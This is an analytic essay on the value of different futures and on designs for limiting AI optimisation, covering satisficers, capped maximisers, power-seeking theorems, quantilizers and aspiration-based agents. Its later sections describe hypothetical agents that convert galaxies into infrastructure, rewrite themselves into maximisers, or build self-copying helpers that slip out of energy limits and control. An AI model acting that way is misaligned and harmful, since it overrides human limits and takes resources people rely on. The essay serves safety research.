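The essay gives many examples of ways a civilisation could go wrong without anyone noticing. It might have the wrong number of people, or treat digital minds as property. It might ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural, or fill the universe with identical lives when variety matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that hardly any choice is safe on every reasonable view, though they don't say which choices are right. They also argue that people can live contentedly in a world with a serious moral flaw, as they often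 have in the past.

Multiplying the scores suits some of these examples better than others. A galaxy of happy clones seems to lose much of its value if variety matters. But a society with less art and more friendship may be about as good as one with the reverse, and then adding the scores would describe the trade-off better.

These numbers also depend heavily on the five factors being independent. If one cause, such as a habit of careful moral reflection, moved all five together, the average value would be about 0.17 instead of 0.03, and roughly 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great by the same test. The real factors are probably partly correlated, since a society that thinks hard about digital minds will probably think about population ethics too. The number of factors also matters, and it seems partly arbitrary. Splitting each of the five into two independent factors would cut the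 average from about 0.03 to about 0.001.

### Why a ceiling on value may not make things easier

The essay's second argument doesn't depend on multiplication. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "easygoing" if many likely futures come close to the best by its standard, and "fussy" if very few do. They conclude that most plausible views are fussy, including most that set an upper limit on value.

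Linear views are fussy for two reasons. A great future must use most of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, since an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. It must also use those galaxies in very nearly the best way. On a linear view, each region contributes its value separately, so some arrangement of matter gives the most value for the resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as many times as possible. The arrangement might be a whole planet with a long history, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. The best future on a linear view could therefore be as repetitive as the cheesecake galaxy, though filled with a better good.

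If value is bounded, a modest civilisation could get close to the ceiling, but this depends largely on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, including any aliens beyond human reach, humanity may add only a small fraction to an enormous total. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so the bounded view becomes nearly linear in practice. For example, take the bounded formula V(r) = M × r / (r + h), with h at one galaxy, and suppose aliens have already filled a trillion galaxies with flourishing. If humanity adds 20 billion more, the last of these adds about 96 per cent as much value as the first.

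The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views can rank one option above another even when, for every level of value, the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching it. Even someone who accepts this must decide how to combine good things with bad ones. Let g be the amount of good, b the amount of bad, and f a curve that levels off. One method handles them separately:

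V = f(g) + f(−b)

The other subtracts first:

V = f(g − b)

Suppose one flourishing star system gets halfway to the ceiling of 1, and the same curve applies to bads. A civilisation fills all 10^22 star systems with flourishing lives, except for one star system's worth of resources, which goes to misery. With the separate method, the good is worth almost 1 and the misery −0.5, so the total is just below 0.5. That future isn't even mostly great, although nearly everything in it is wonderful. If the badness of misery has no limit, as Moorhouse and MacAskill think plausible, the total is even lower.

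Subtracting first gives an easygoing view, since the tiny amount of misery barely changes the total. But it has an odd consequence called scale-tipping. Suppose millions of galaxies of misery exactly balance millions of galaxies of happiness, so that the future is no better than extinction. Adding a common-sense utopia around one star would then turn that future into a mostly great one.

On the easygoing view, a universe filled with cheesecake is also nearly as good as possible. If a cheesecake galaxy has a millionth of the value of a flourishing one, cheesecake in all 20 billion galaxies is equivalent to 20,000 flourishing galaxies, or about 2 × 10^15 flourishing star systems. If one such system gets halfway to the ceiling on value, this universe is within a thousand-trillionth of it. It therefore counts as a eutopia and beats common-sense utopia, which reaches only half the maximum. According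 to the essay, bounded views allow scale to compensate for inefficient uses of resources, even one as extremely inefficient as cheesecake is here. Anyone who holds a bounded view and wants to condemn the cheesecake universe has to give cheesecake a low ceiling of its own, or no value at all.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider someone who is unsure which view is right and divides their confidence equally among three. Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on each of the two bounded ones, for an average of about 0.53. This average assumes that the three views agree on the size of the gap between extinction and the best feasible future. In the 1920s, astronomers began to find that the universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. By this method, someone who learned the news should have given the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former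 weight in familiar choices, which seems absurd. Other methods give the unbounded view more influence, though Moorhouse and MacAskill say none of them is secure.

### Objections to "No Easy Eutopia"

The blog post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* objects that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures that are worse than nothing. Humanity could spread suffering wildlife across the galaxies or mistreat digital minds on a vast scale, in which case giving humanity more power would do harm. This is a fair criticism of the product model, and allowing negative factors wouldn't fix the model, since two of them would multiply to a positive number. The essay's later discussion of bounded views does include bad things, however. In an online question session, *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill had set negative futures aside to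 keep the argument focused, not because they thought such futures very unlikely.

In the same session he warned against assuming that a future with a very low value on this scale would be barren. A future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value could be far better than today's world, with real joy and discovery. The scale measures missed opportunity, so it's a poor guide to what living in a future would be like. The cheesecake universe and common-sense utopia can both have values near zero, even though the first is a wasteland and the second is a wonderful place to live.

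Many people would refuse to risk extinction for a better future because they think it wrong to gamble with everyone's lives, so their refusal doesn't show how good they think common-sense utopia is. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that someone could consider the gamble the better prospect and still think it wrong to choose it. But this makes it hard to use reactions to gambles as evidence for or against their conclusion about value.

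Even if the target is narrow, people might still hit it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed for them. "No Easy Eutopia" therefore concerns what happens if nobody makes a serious effort to find and promote the best outcomes. One commenter on the summary doubts that the answers matter yet, because either way the practical task is to solve AI alignment and make sure that well-intentioned people are in charge, who could then work out the ethics at leisure.

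### Whether futures are either near-worthless or near-best

The cheesecake galaxy is an extreme case, and its relevance to the future depends partly on how common the cases in between are. Bostrom has proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A takeover by the cheesecake agent would be one such catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi argue that the rule makes sense only if likely futures fall into two clusters, one with almost no value and one with nearly the highest value, an assumption they call Dichotomy.

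They split the benefit of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, with the subscript x for taking the action and b for doing nothing special:

Benefit = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the value of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the value of improving the futures that escape it. If Dichotomy holds, the second term is always small.

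Their example shows how much could be at stake if it doesn't hold. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian habits would make the future permanently 5 per cent less valuable. If the future without that government is worth 1 if humanity survives, maxipok favours forming the government even though doing so has an expected value of 0.95, compared with 0.99 for doing nothing.

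MacAskill and Assadi consider several defences of Dichotomy. One is that any reasonably good civilisation may drift towards the best one. In one version of this argument, people soon have enough for themselves but never enough for their moral goals, so the very rich might spend almost everything on those goals. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the goals people never have enough for might be wrong or selfish. Someone might want endless temples to a favourite god, or want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Someone could also spend whatever is left over on cheesecake.

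Another possible defence is that value has a low ceiling, which most surviving civilisations might come close to. Besides the problem with ceilings already described, the authors argue that there is no plausible limit to how bad things can get. They imagine a solar system full of beings in agony, and find it hard to believe that ten times as many would be only slightly worse. If badness is unlimited and goodness has a low ceiling, some bad futures could be far worse than others, and even a minuscule chance of the worst ones could make human survival bad in expectation.

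The last defence is that the best use of resources might be vastly better than nearly every other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical best good "valorium". If valorium produces over a thousand times as much value as the alternatives, a future without it has almost no value by comparison. The fact that almost every arrangement of matter is worthless doesn't show that valorium is this much better, because the relevant alternatives are the things future people are likely to make. Similarly, General Motors makes cars even though almost every arrangement of metal fails to be one.

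The evidence about valorium is thin. Some of it suggests that the best experiences are far more intense than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Other evidence points the opposite way. Perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. People also seem reluctant to trade ten years as good as their best moments for a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten years of the best possible experience. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right, since all this evidence comes from humans, whose brains did not evolve to reach the highest possible wellbeing.

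Their most convincing argument against Dichotomy is that different groups might divide the universe. If a flourishing civilisation holds 30 per cent of the galaxies and a cheesecake agent holds the rest, the future has a value of about 0.3 on a linear view, even before the two sides trade. The civilisation's share could also be 10 or 60 per cent, and events this century might affect it. The argument holds even if valorium exists, because some groups might make it while others don't. So the all-cheesecake galaxy usefully illustrates the bottom of the scale, but we have little reason to expect the future to be at either extreme.

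### A physical limit to value

A claim that a galaxy of cheesecake loses 99.9999 per cent of possible value makes sense only if possible value is finite. Sandberg and Manheim argue that it is, starting with economic growth. At 2 per cent a year, the world economy would become 10^860 times larger in 100,000 years. But nothing travels faster than light, so the volume a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any steady percentage growth.

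Sandberg and Manheim illustrate the limit with their own trivial good, plutonium-239, which costs about $5 a milligram. At that price, the entire mass of the Milky Way turned into plutonium would be worth about $1.5 × 10^49. They compare this with $50 quadrillion, their estimate of the present value of all future human production at today's level. Growing from that sum to the plutonium's value over 100,000 years would require an annual return of only 0.075 per cent. They then turn the same mass into people who each produce $1 million of value a year, ignoring the need for food and air. The required return rises to just 0.08 per cent.

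No buyer would pay $5 a milligram for a galaxy of plutonium, and Sandberg and Manheim warn against stretching ordinary economic assumptions this far. They note that more blueberries are better at first, but that assuming this holds at any volume eventually leads to absurdities. The calculation is still useful because it shows that compound growth would eventually exceed the galaxy's total value, even at generous prices.

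Sandberg and Manheim base their broader limit on information. The volume within reach over 100,000 years could store at most about 10^134 bits, so even an AI that cared only about storing the largest possible number as its score would run out of room. They argue more generally that physical beings can value outcomes only insofar as physical brains can represent and compare them, so the value at stake in any decision is finite, though this limit doesn't determine how much cheesecake is worth.

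### To the cheesecake agent, human lives are the trivial good

All these comparisons measure value by human standards. The cheesecake agent could do the same arithmetic using its own standards. If it values a galaxy of cheesecake at 1 and a galaxy of flourishing lives at one millionth, then the galaxy of flourishing lives lacks 99.9999 per cent of the value it could have had. Expected-value theory can't settle the dispute, because it provides no common unit for comparing different agents' values.

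In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky responds to a critic who accuses him of provincial human values. The critic imagines a galaxy of strange beings who find great meaning in goals no human could understand. Yudkowsky says he would welcome such a galaxy, and that this is what the future looks like if things go right. But the wish for variety and for minds unlike one's own is itself a human value, and a paperclip maximiser doesn't share it. This is a good answer to anyone who expects the cheesecake universe to be wonderfully alien, but it doesn't explain why human standards should count for more than the agent's.

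The two goods differ in one way that doesn't depend on who is judging. People have a point of view and cheesecake doesn't, and the agent fills the galaxy with cheesecake rather than with beings that enjoy it. If wellbeing consists of good experiences, the finished galaxy contains hardly any wellbeing, except perhaps the agent's own. If it consists of getting what one wants, the galaxy contains one extremely satisfied agent, and it's unclear how much that should count. MacAskill and Assadi raise the same difficulty about a being that wants a wonderful life far more intensely than people want theirs. It might get enormously more satisfaction from that life, or it might just be harder to please.

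Moral realists, who think that moral facts hold whatever anyone believes, can say that the agent is wrong about what matters, and that the symmetry is no deeper than the one between two people who disagree about the age of the Earth. But even if realism is true, the agent may not listen. MacAskill and Assadi argue that even a human dictator who learned the moral truth might not care about it, or might arrange never to hear arguments that would change their mind. Humans could also be wrong about what matters. If pleasure is the only good, ordinary human lives are closer to the cheesecake end of the scale than most people would like, because a civilisation of friendship, art and discovery uses resources that could have supported far more bliss.

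Anti-realists think there are no facts about value beyond what people and other agents value. This doesn't make the cheesecake universe and the flourishing one equally good, because "equally good" is also a ranking, and neither the humans nor the agent accepts it. Yudkowsky similarly argues that any standard for improving on human values would have to come from human brains. An anti-realist can therefore oppose the cheesecake agent as firmly as a realist does, but can't claim that the agent has made a mistake.

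For cheesecake, then, the choice between realism and anti-realism makes little practical difference. It matters more in disagreements among humans, to which the fragility argument also applies. If a small difference in values leads to a huge difference in outcomes when someone optimises hard enough, two thoughtful people could each regard the other's ideal universe as nearly worthless. Someone who values only pleasure might fill the universe with machines in constant bliss, while someone who also values knowledge and friendship might see those machines as no less trivial than cheesecake. A realist can hope that further inquiry will show which of them is right, while an anti-realist has to decide how much difference to tolerate.

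Moorhouse describes a disagreement of this kind about advanced AI. On what he calls the "humanity forever" view, a great future must remain recognisably human in its values, and a civilisation run by AI successors might lack what people care about today, even if it reflected deeply and did nothing people would find offensive. On the opposing view, which he associates with Dan Faggella's idea of a "Worthy Successor", a great future must be radically different from humanity. Both sides want to avoid obvious catastrophes such as the cheesecake galaxy, but they could disagree profoundly about what should come next. Moorhouse thinks they may be able to trade and compromise.

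## Why a simple "good enough" threshold may not restrain an agent

If an agent that always wants more cheesecake would take the whole galaxy, the obvious remedy is to build one that wants a limited amount. An agent content with a million cheesecakes needs farmland, cows and a large bakery, and has no use for most of a planet, let alone a galaxy.

This intuition is partly right, but "content with a million" could describe two different designs, which go wrong in different ways. A capped maximiser has a score that stops rising at a million cheesecakes, and it picks the plan with the highest expected score. A threshold satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score is high enough.

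### Counting the cheesecakes again

Suppose the capped maximiser scores 1 if at least a million cheesecakes exist and 0 otherwise, so a plan's expected score is the probability that the million exist. The agent bakes until its sensors report a million, but sensors can fail, so it puts the probability at 0.999. It could stop there, or it could take some planets apart and build equipment to recount and guard the cheesecakes, which would raise the probability to 0.999999.

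EV(stop) = 0.999

EV(count and guard) = 0.999999

The gain is less than one in a thousand, but a maximiser still chooses the higher probability, and its score doesn't include the loss of the planets. It then faces the same choice again, because more machinery might raise the probability to 0.9999999. The gains shrink quickly but never quite reach zero.

Bostrom made this argument about paperclips in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He says a sensible agent never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, since its memories may be false or it may have hallucinated the whole production run. He calls the result "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment that serves its goal. A galaxy lost this way would hold a million cheesecakes and an enormous quantity of scales, cameras and fortifications, which is no better for everyone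 else than a galaxy full of cheesecake.

Asking for exactly a million doesn't help, because the agent would stop making more at a million but would still have a reason to recount. Bostrom also considers a range, from 999,000 to 1,001,000 paperclips. A range is easier to hit, but the agent would have the same doubt about whether it had succeeded. The goal need not involve making objects. In another of his examples, an AI that has to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, turns the solar system into computers to work on it.

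*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. That seems a fair criticism of stories in which machines enjoy domination. It doesn't apply to the counting agent, which doesn't enjoy power and expands only because it is still slightly unsure that it has met its goal and has no other use for the available matter.

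The argument is weaker where it assumes the agent has nothing to lose. Suppose taking the planets carries a 0.2 per cent risk of a war that destroys the cheesecakes. The chance of success falls to about 0.998, so the agent does better to stop. In this example, any risk above about 0.1 per cent would deter it. A linear maximiser with a galaxy to gain would accept a far larger risk, so the cap does restrain the agent somewhat. But it protects only neighbours strong enough to fight back. The agent may prefer to get rid of weak ones in case they ever threaten its cheesecakes.

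A deadline may help more. *Superintelligence 12* suggests that short time horizons make long-term infrastructure investment less worthwhile. If the score depends only on how many cheesecakes exist at midnight tonight, nothing the agent does after midnight can change it, and the agent can't convert a galaxy by midnight. An instruction to act "as soon as possible" sets no such cutoff. Gallow's milk-delivering agent would deliver the milk before doing anything else, but it could then spend the rest of time checking that it had delivered it, in case it needed to try again.

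### Setting the threshold on the plan

With a threshold of 0.99, a satisficer could choose either of the same two plans. Stopping after baking passes with a probability of 0.999, so the agent has no reason to recount. But the larger plan, to count and guard, also passes, so the agent may choose it even without a reason to prefer it.

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a LessWrong post, begins with the appeal of this design. His satisficer values paperclips linearly and has a target of nine. Once it is 90 per cent sure that it has built ten, its expected number is nine, which meets its target. It doesn't try to fill the universe with paperclips, as an unbounded maximiser would, or keep counting the ones it has, as a capped maximiser would.

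It matters whether the limit applies to the expected number or to the number itself. One commenter on the post distinguishes two formulas. With n for the number of cheesecakes and N for the target, they are

min(E[n], N)

E[min(n, N)]

Suppose N is a million and a gamble has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing 10^16 cheesecakes and otherwise produces none. The expected number is ten million, so the gamble scores the full million by the upper formula, although it almost certainly produces nothing. The lower formula counts at most a million cheesecakes in any outcome, so it gives the same gamble a score of 0.001. An agent that only needs a high average can therefore accept a reckless bet. A threshold on the probability of getting a million cheesecakes avoids this problem, so the satisficer with a threshold of 0.99 is the better version to examine.

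Even this version doesn't determine what the agent will do. Bostrom imagines an AI that stops searching at the first plan it finds with a 95 per cent chance of success. If the first plan it considers is the one with the highest possible chance of success, that plan passes and the AI carries it out, including all the infrastructure it calls for. A person would probably think of a bakery first, having seen bakeries, but an artificial agent might search in a completely different order.

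Maximisers must break ties too, but they rarely find two plans with exactly the same expected value. A satisficer with an easy target may have an enormous number of acceptable plans, so most of its behaviour depends on the tie-breaking rule. Armstrong later wrote a post called "Satisficers' undefined behaviour", which LessWrong's index page *Satisficer* dates to March 2015. The page dates two more of his posts, on defining and creating a limited satisficer, to six days later.

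### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

In the 2011 post, Armstrong argued for something stronger, that a satisficer able to improve itself has an easy way to meet its target, which is to become a maximiser. He starts from an inequality. For an agent A and a utility function U,

E[U if A maximises U] ≥ E[U if A satisfices U]

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected U and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so replacing the satisficer with a maximiser can't lower expected U. Armstrong makes an exception for cases where other agents penalise the agent for being a maximiser.

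He then supposes that some strategy S would meet the satisficer's target. The satisficer could carry out S itself, or it could rewrite itself as a maximiser that would carry out S. By the inequality, rewriting would meet the target too. If S is complicated and rewriting is simple, as it would be for an agent that already improves its own code, then rewriting is easier. Armstrong concludes that, unless programmers ban every variant of this trick, people should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers.

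Some commenters doubted the inequality. One pointed out that a satisficer might prefer cautious strategies that a maximiser would reject. Armstrong answered that this caution makes the satisficer worse at maximising expected utility. He is right about that, at least if the new maximiser calculates correctly, since the inequality follows almost directly from the definition of a maximiser.

The more serious objection is that a satisficer has no reason to care about the inequality. If its current plan already meets the threshold, it gains nothing from a plan with a higher expected U. A commenter raised this with Armstrong, who replied that becoming a maximiser would satisfy the agent's requirement, whereas staying a satisficer might not. His reply shows that rewriting itself is an acceptable plan for the satisficer, but not that the satisficer wants to do it.

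In some situations, though, only rewriting is acceptable. A commenter called BruceyB describes Sally, a satisficer on a game show with a target of nine paperclips. The show begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. As a satisficer she can't turn down the nine, because nine meets her target. Her expected number before the toss is therefore

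½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

which falls short. A maximiser would turn down the nine and take the ten:

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Sally can meet her target only by becoming a maximiser before the coin toss.

The example works only for a narrow range of targets. Sally has a reason to change only if her target is above 8.5 and no higher than nine. As a satisficer, she would already meet a target of 8.5 or lower, and rewriting wouldn't get her to one above nine.

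Sally also needs to rewrite herself only because she judges each move separately. An agent that chose a whole strategy in advance could adopt the strategy "turn down the nine" and remain a satisficer. Armstrong accepted this point and added a note to his post saying that such satisficers would still behave as maximisers in many situations. Another commenter thought this went too far, because whenever several strategies meet the target, the agent can still choose among them by its original tie-breaking rule. This objection seems correct. Sally acts like a maximiser because her target is as high as anyone could achieve in the game, whereas an agent that wants a million cheesecakes and has a planet to make them on has a target far below what it could achieve.

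Someone might try to stop a satisficer from changing by also requiring that its expected utility never fall below the target. Armstrong answers that the agent would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it met the target, since its estimate can't fall if it receives no new information. The owner of a cheesecake agent might be happy for it to switch off, but the extra requirement doesn't restrict what the agent does before then.

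So the post's title claims too much, because satisficers don't generally want to become maximisers. But a satisficer has no reason to avoid becoming one, and may do so if rewriting itself is the first acceptable plan it finds or the one that takes the least effort.

### Leaving the baking to something else

A satisficer could cause the same trouble even if its programmers have stopped it from altering its own code. One commenter on Armstrong's post thinks the real problem is that a simple, effective way to satisfice is often to build a maximising helper that gathers resources. The helper may carry on after the satisficer has reached its goal.

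The helper doesn't need to be a maximiser, or even to have goals or compare options. Suppose an agent that wants a million cheesecakes designs an oven that bakes one cheesecake and builds one copy of itself each day, and every copy does the same. After n days the ovens have baked 2^n − 1 cheesecakes. The agent has enough after 20 days, when the total is 1,048,575, but the ovens never stop, and after 40 days they have baked about 1.1 trillion if the ingredients last.

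An off switch would prevent this, but designing one is an extra step, and the plan without one meets the target equally well. A satisficer that prefers simple plans may well leave the switch out. A rule against building maximisers wouldn't cover the ovens either. Armstrong agreed in the comments that it would be "very tricky" to code a ban on unleashing or becoming a maximiser "or something similar".

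This worry seems stronger than the one about self-rewriting because it doesn't depend on a special situation like Sally's. People hand work to machines and organisations all the time, often without working out how to stop them.

### Why many decision rules tend towards power

The theorem on power described earlier, from Turner and colleagues, covers only optimal policies. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that agents can tend to seek power without being optimal, so a satisficer may do so too. A decision rule only has to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings, such as its utility function, can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another.

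They return to Pac-Man, simplified to three final outcomes. He can die at once, or stay alive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. The table assigns example utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in every possible order. For each order, it shows what a maximiser does and what happens with a satisficer that has a threshold of 3 and picks at random among the outcomes that reach it.

| Utility of death | Utility of cherry | Utility of apple | Maximiser picks | Satisficer's chance of staying alive |
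|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | 100% |

The maximiser stays alive in four of the six cases. The satisficer's chance of staying alive, averaged over the six cases, is also two thirds. The average would be the same with a threshold of 7, or with one low enough for every outcome to pass. This is because two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to be alive, and the satisficer's rule distinguishes between outcomes only by their utilities.

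The general theorem is a counting argument. Let A and B be sets of outcomes, and suppose that each setting that favours A can be rearranged in n different ways to favour B, with no rearrangement counted twice. Then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In many environments, the outcomes open to an agent that has gained power far outnumber the rest, so n can be very large. Turner has extended the argument to any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, including a rule that picks the worst one.

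Turner and Tadepalli define "tend" across settings, so it doesn't describe a particular agent's habit or desire. A Pac-Man whose utility function ranks death highest still goes to the ghost. One rule in the paper ignores utilities and picks an outcome at random, and even this rule tends to seek power, because most of the outcomes require staying alive. But a rule that always picks death isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

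The result also depends on what the agent is choosing between. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player begins with five possible actions. Suppose the character will die unless it climbs down a ladder. A retargetable rule that chooses among the actions themselves tends to pick one of the other four, so the character tends to die. If the rule instead scores where the character ends up later, most reward functions favour climbing down and staying alive. The tendency towards power therefore appears in agents that plan for distant outcomes and can bring them about, unlike a Pac-Man that moves at random and soon gets eaten.

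Suppose the cheesecake satisficer has 1,000 acceptable outcomes and can reach 999 of them only by first taking control of the galaxy. If it picks one at random, with an equal chance for each, it will almost certainly take the galaxy. But an agent that started with ordinary bakeries and stopped at the first one that was good enough would rarely reach the other 999 outcomes. The theorem gives no reason to expect one kind of search over the other.

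The 2022 result shares the earlier theorem's limits, since it also weighs every rearrangement equally and treats power as having options. Turner and Tadepalli only speculate that capable systems would take power from people. Thorstad argues that the original theorem doesn't establish the stronger thesis he thinks the case for catastrophe needs, and he expects many of his objections to apply to its successors. The 2022 result does undermine the idea that satisficing is safe merely because it isn't maximising, but it is much less informative about how a particular satisficer, with a particular goal and way of searching, would behave.

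### What a working restraint has to add

Both designs depend entirely on the cheesecake score. Taking apart a planet changes that score only through its effect on cheesecake, so lowering the ceiling or moving the threshold can't protect the planet. A working restraint has to limit something else, such as the resources the agent uses, its side effects or the way it searches for plans.

A penalty for using resources is the simplest to calculate. Suppose the plan to count and guard uses 100 planets, and the agent loses 0.0001 from its score for each one. The plan's score falls from 0.999999 to 0.989999. The capped maximiser now prefers to stop after baking, and the threshold satisficer rejects the plan because it no longer reaches 0.99. But if the penalty is only 0.000001 per planet, the plan loses just 0.0001 in total, so the capped maximiser goes ahead and the satisficer finds the plan acceptable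 again.

Commenters on *Superintelligence 12* propose fixed limits instead, on the energy an agent may use, the area it may touch or the computing it may do. These limits don't require finding the right penalty for using resources, but they do depend on what counts as the agent's own use. The commenter who suggests an energy limit says that it would "somehow" have to include all activity under the agent's control. Self-copying ovens can still evade that limit, because the agent uses very little energy to build the first oven, and by the time the ovens are using up a planet, they may no longer be under its control.

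Another commenter would tell the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise stopping the world from going on as usual. They argue that an AI able to understand "make 10 paperclips" could understand the rest as well. Perhaps it could, but understanding the instruction doesn't settle how much disturbance is too much, since even a small bakery changes the world a little. If the AI also maximises the probability that it has carried out the whole instruction, it might still take over the world to make sure that nothing disturbs it.

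Limiting side effects therefore requires a way to measure them. Turner discussed one approach, attainable utility preservation, on the podcast AXRP (2021). It aims to discourage an agent from changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. Taking over a galaxy would greatly increase what the agent could do, so it would count as a large side effect even if it did not affect the cheesecake score.

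A longer list of thresholds might also help. In the comments on Armstrong's post, someone suggests that an agent with hundreds of targets would find it hard to meet them all while ruining everything else people care about. Armstrong replied that such an agent is still a satisficer with a single target, because it can combine its scores. For two targets N₁ and N₂, the combined requirement is

E[min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)] > 0

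This is stricter than meeting each target on average, because a surplus of one good can't make up for a shortage of the other. But the commenter's point holds however many scores the agent has. If one of its targets is that everyone on Earth stays alive and free, a plan that uses them as ingredients fails, however much cheesecake it produces. This protects only what is on the list of targets and whatever happens to depend on it.

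Limiting the search would mean controlling which plans the agent considers, and in what order. Simon's food-seeking creatures made only small plans because their abilities were limited. A very capable agent would need a deliberate limit instead, such as starting with plans that people have already used safely. Quantilizers and aspiration-based agents both build restraint into the way they choose. Quantilizers pick at random from the better-scoring part of a trusted set of actions, while aspiration-based agents aim for a chosen level of achievement instead of the highest.

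## Designs that limit how hard an AI system optimises

### Quantilizers

A maximiser always takes its top-ranked plan, so it may well destroy anything the ranking leaves out. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers as a milder alternative. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her proposal, gives the example of a maximiser whose task is to make money on the stock market and which ignores whether it causes a crash.

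A quantilizer needs a utility function, a fraction q and a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each available action. The base distribution describes how somebody trustworthy would act, for example how often human bakers choose each way of running a bakery. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1, it imitates the bakers. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions the bakers might conceivably take.

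Suppose there are a million equally likely plans, and the one that makes the most cheesecake involves taking the planet apart. A maximiser chooses that plan, while a quantilizer with q set to 1 per cent picks at random from the best 10,000 plans, so it has a one in 10,000 chance of choosing it.

The general guarantee takes only two lines. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Actions outside the top fraction get no probability, and the others get their base probability divided by q, so that the total is 1. For every action, therefore,

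Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let h(a) be the expected harm from action a, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ Q(a) × h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × h(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution. If the bakers have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q set to 1 per cent has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance. The designer doesn't have to measure the harm or even know what kind of harm it might be. This is the design's main attraction, because the problem with the stock market agent was that nobody had put the crash into its utility function.

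No other rule gets more expected utility with the same guarantee. If a rule gave some action a probability higher than γ(a)/q, a harm caused only by that action would break the bound. A rule that keeps the bound for all possible harms must therefore give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. Within those limits, expected utility is highest when the rule gives the top-ranked action its maximum probability, then the next, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, as a quantilizer does.

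It is already easy to do something close to this with a language model by drawing 100 answers and keeping the one that scores best. The chance of keeping a particular answer can't exceed the chance of drawing it at least once, which is at most 100 times its probability in a single draw. So the same bound holds, with 100 in place of 1/q.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how safe the base is, however. If the bakers cause a disaster 2 per cent of the time, the bound at q = 1 per cent is 200 per cent, which rules out nothing. A base that treats all acceptable outcomes alike can be even worse. The satisficer that picked at random among 1,000 acceptable outcomes, and so nearly always took the galaxy, was in effect a quantilizer with such a base. A quantilizer gives people no more weight than a maximiser does, so all its restraint comes from the base. Human behaviour seems a much better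 base, but the derivation assumes that an action does the same harm whoever takes it. A plan that did little damage when one baker tried it might do a great deal when a million copies of an AI system try it in the same week.

Repeated choices are also a serious problem. An agent with a one-in-ten-thousand risk of disaster per choice can expect about one disaster in ten thousand choices. The problem is much worse for disasters that need several steps. Suppose a disaster takes three steps in a row, and the bakers take each step 1 per cent of the time, independently. They complete the sequence one time in a million. But if each step ranks in the top 1 per cent when it comes up, a quantilizer that chooses afresh each time will take all three with certainty, because the factor of 100 applies at every step.

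If an agent picks one whole plan at the start, including how it will respond to events, that factor applies only once. But the agent then needs a trustworthy base distribution over entire plans. With the best-of-100 method, an agent running a bakery would have to simulate the bakery's whole lifetime a hundred times before it started work.

### Aspiration-based agents

A quantilizer still treats more as better within its trusted set. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. Their agent has a model of the world, a list of quantities to track, and a set of acceptable expected totals for those quantities, called an aspiration. In one of their examples, the agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent misses this target if it buys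 twelve pieces, just as it does if it buys eight.

The agent first works out which expected totals it can reach. For a single quantity, such as cheesecakes, it computes the lowest and highest expected totals reachable from each state and after each action. It can reach any expected total in between by mixing the policies that achieve these two. For d quantities, it uses d + 1 reference policies, whose expected totals mark the corners of a region that the agent can reach (a triangle when there are two quantities).

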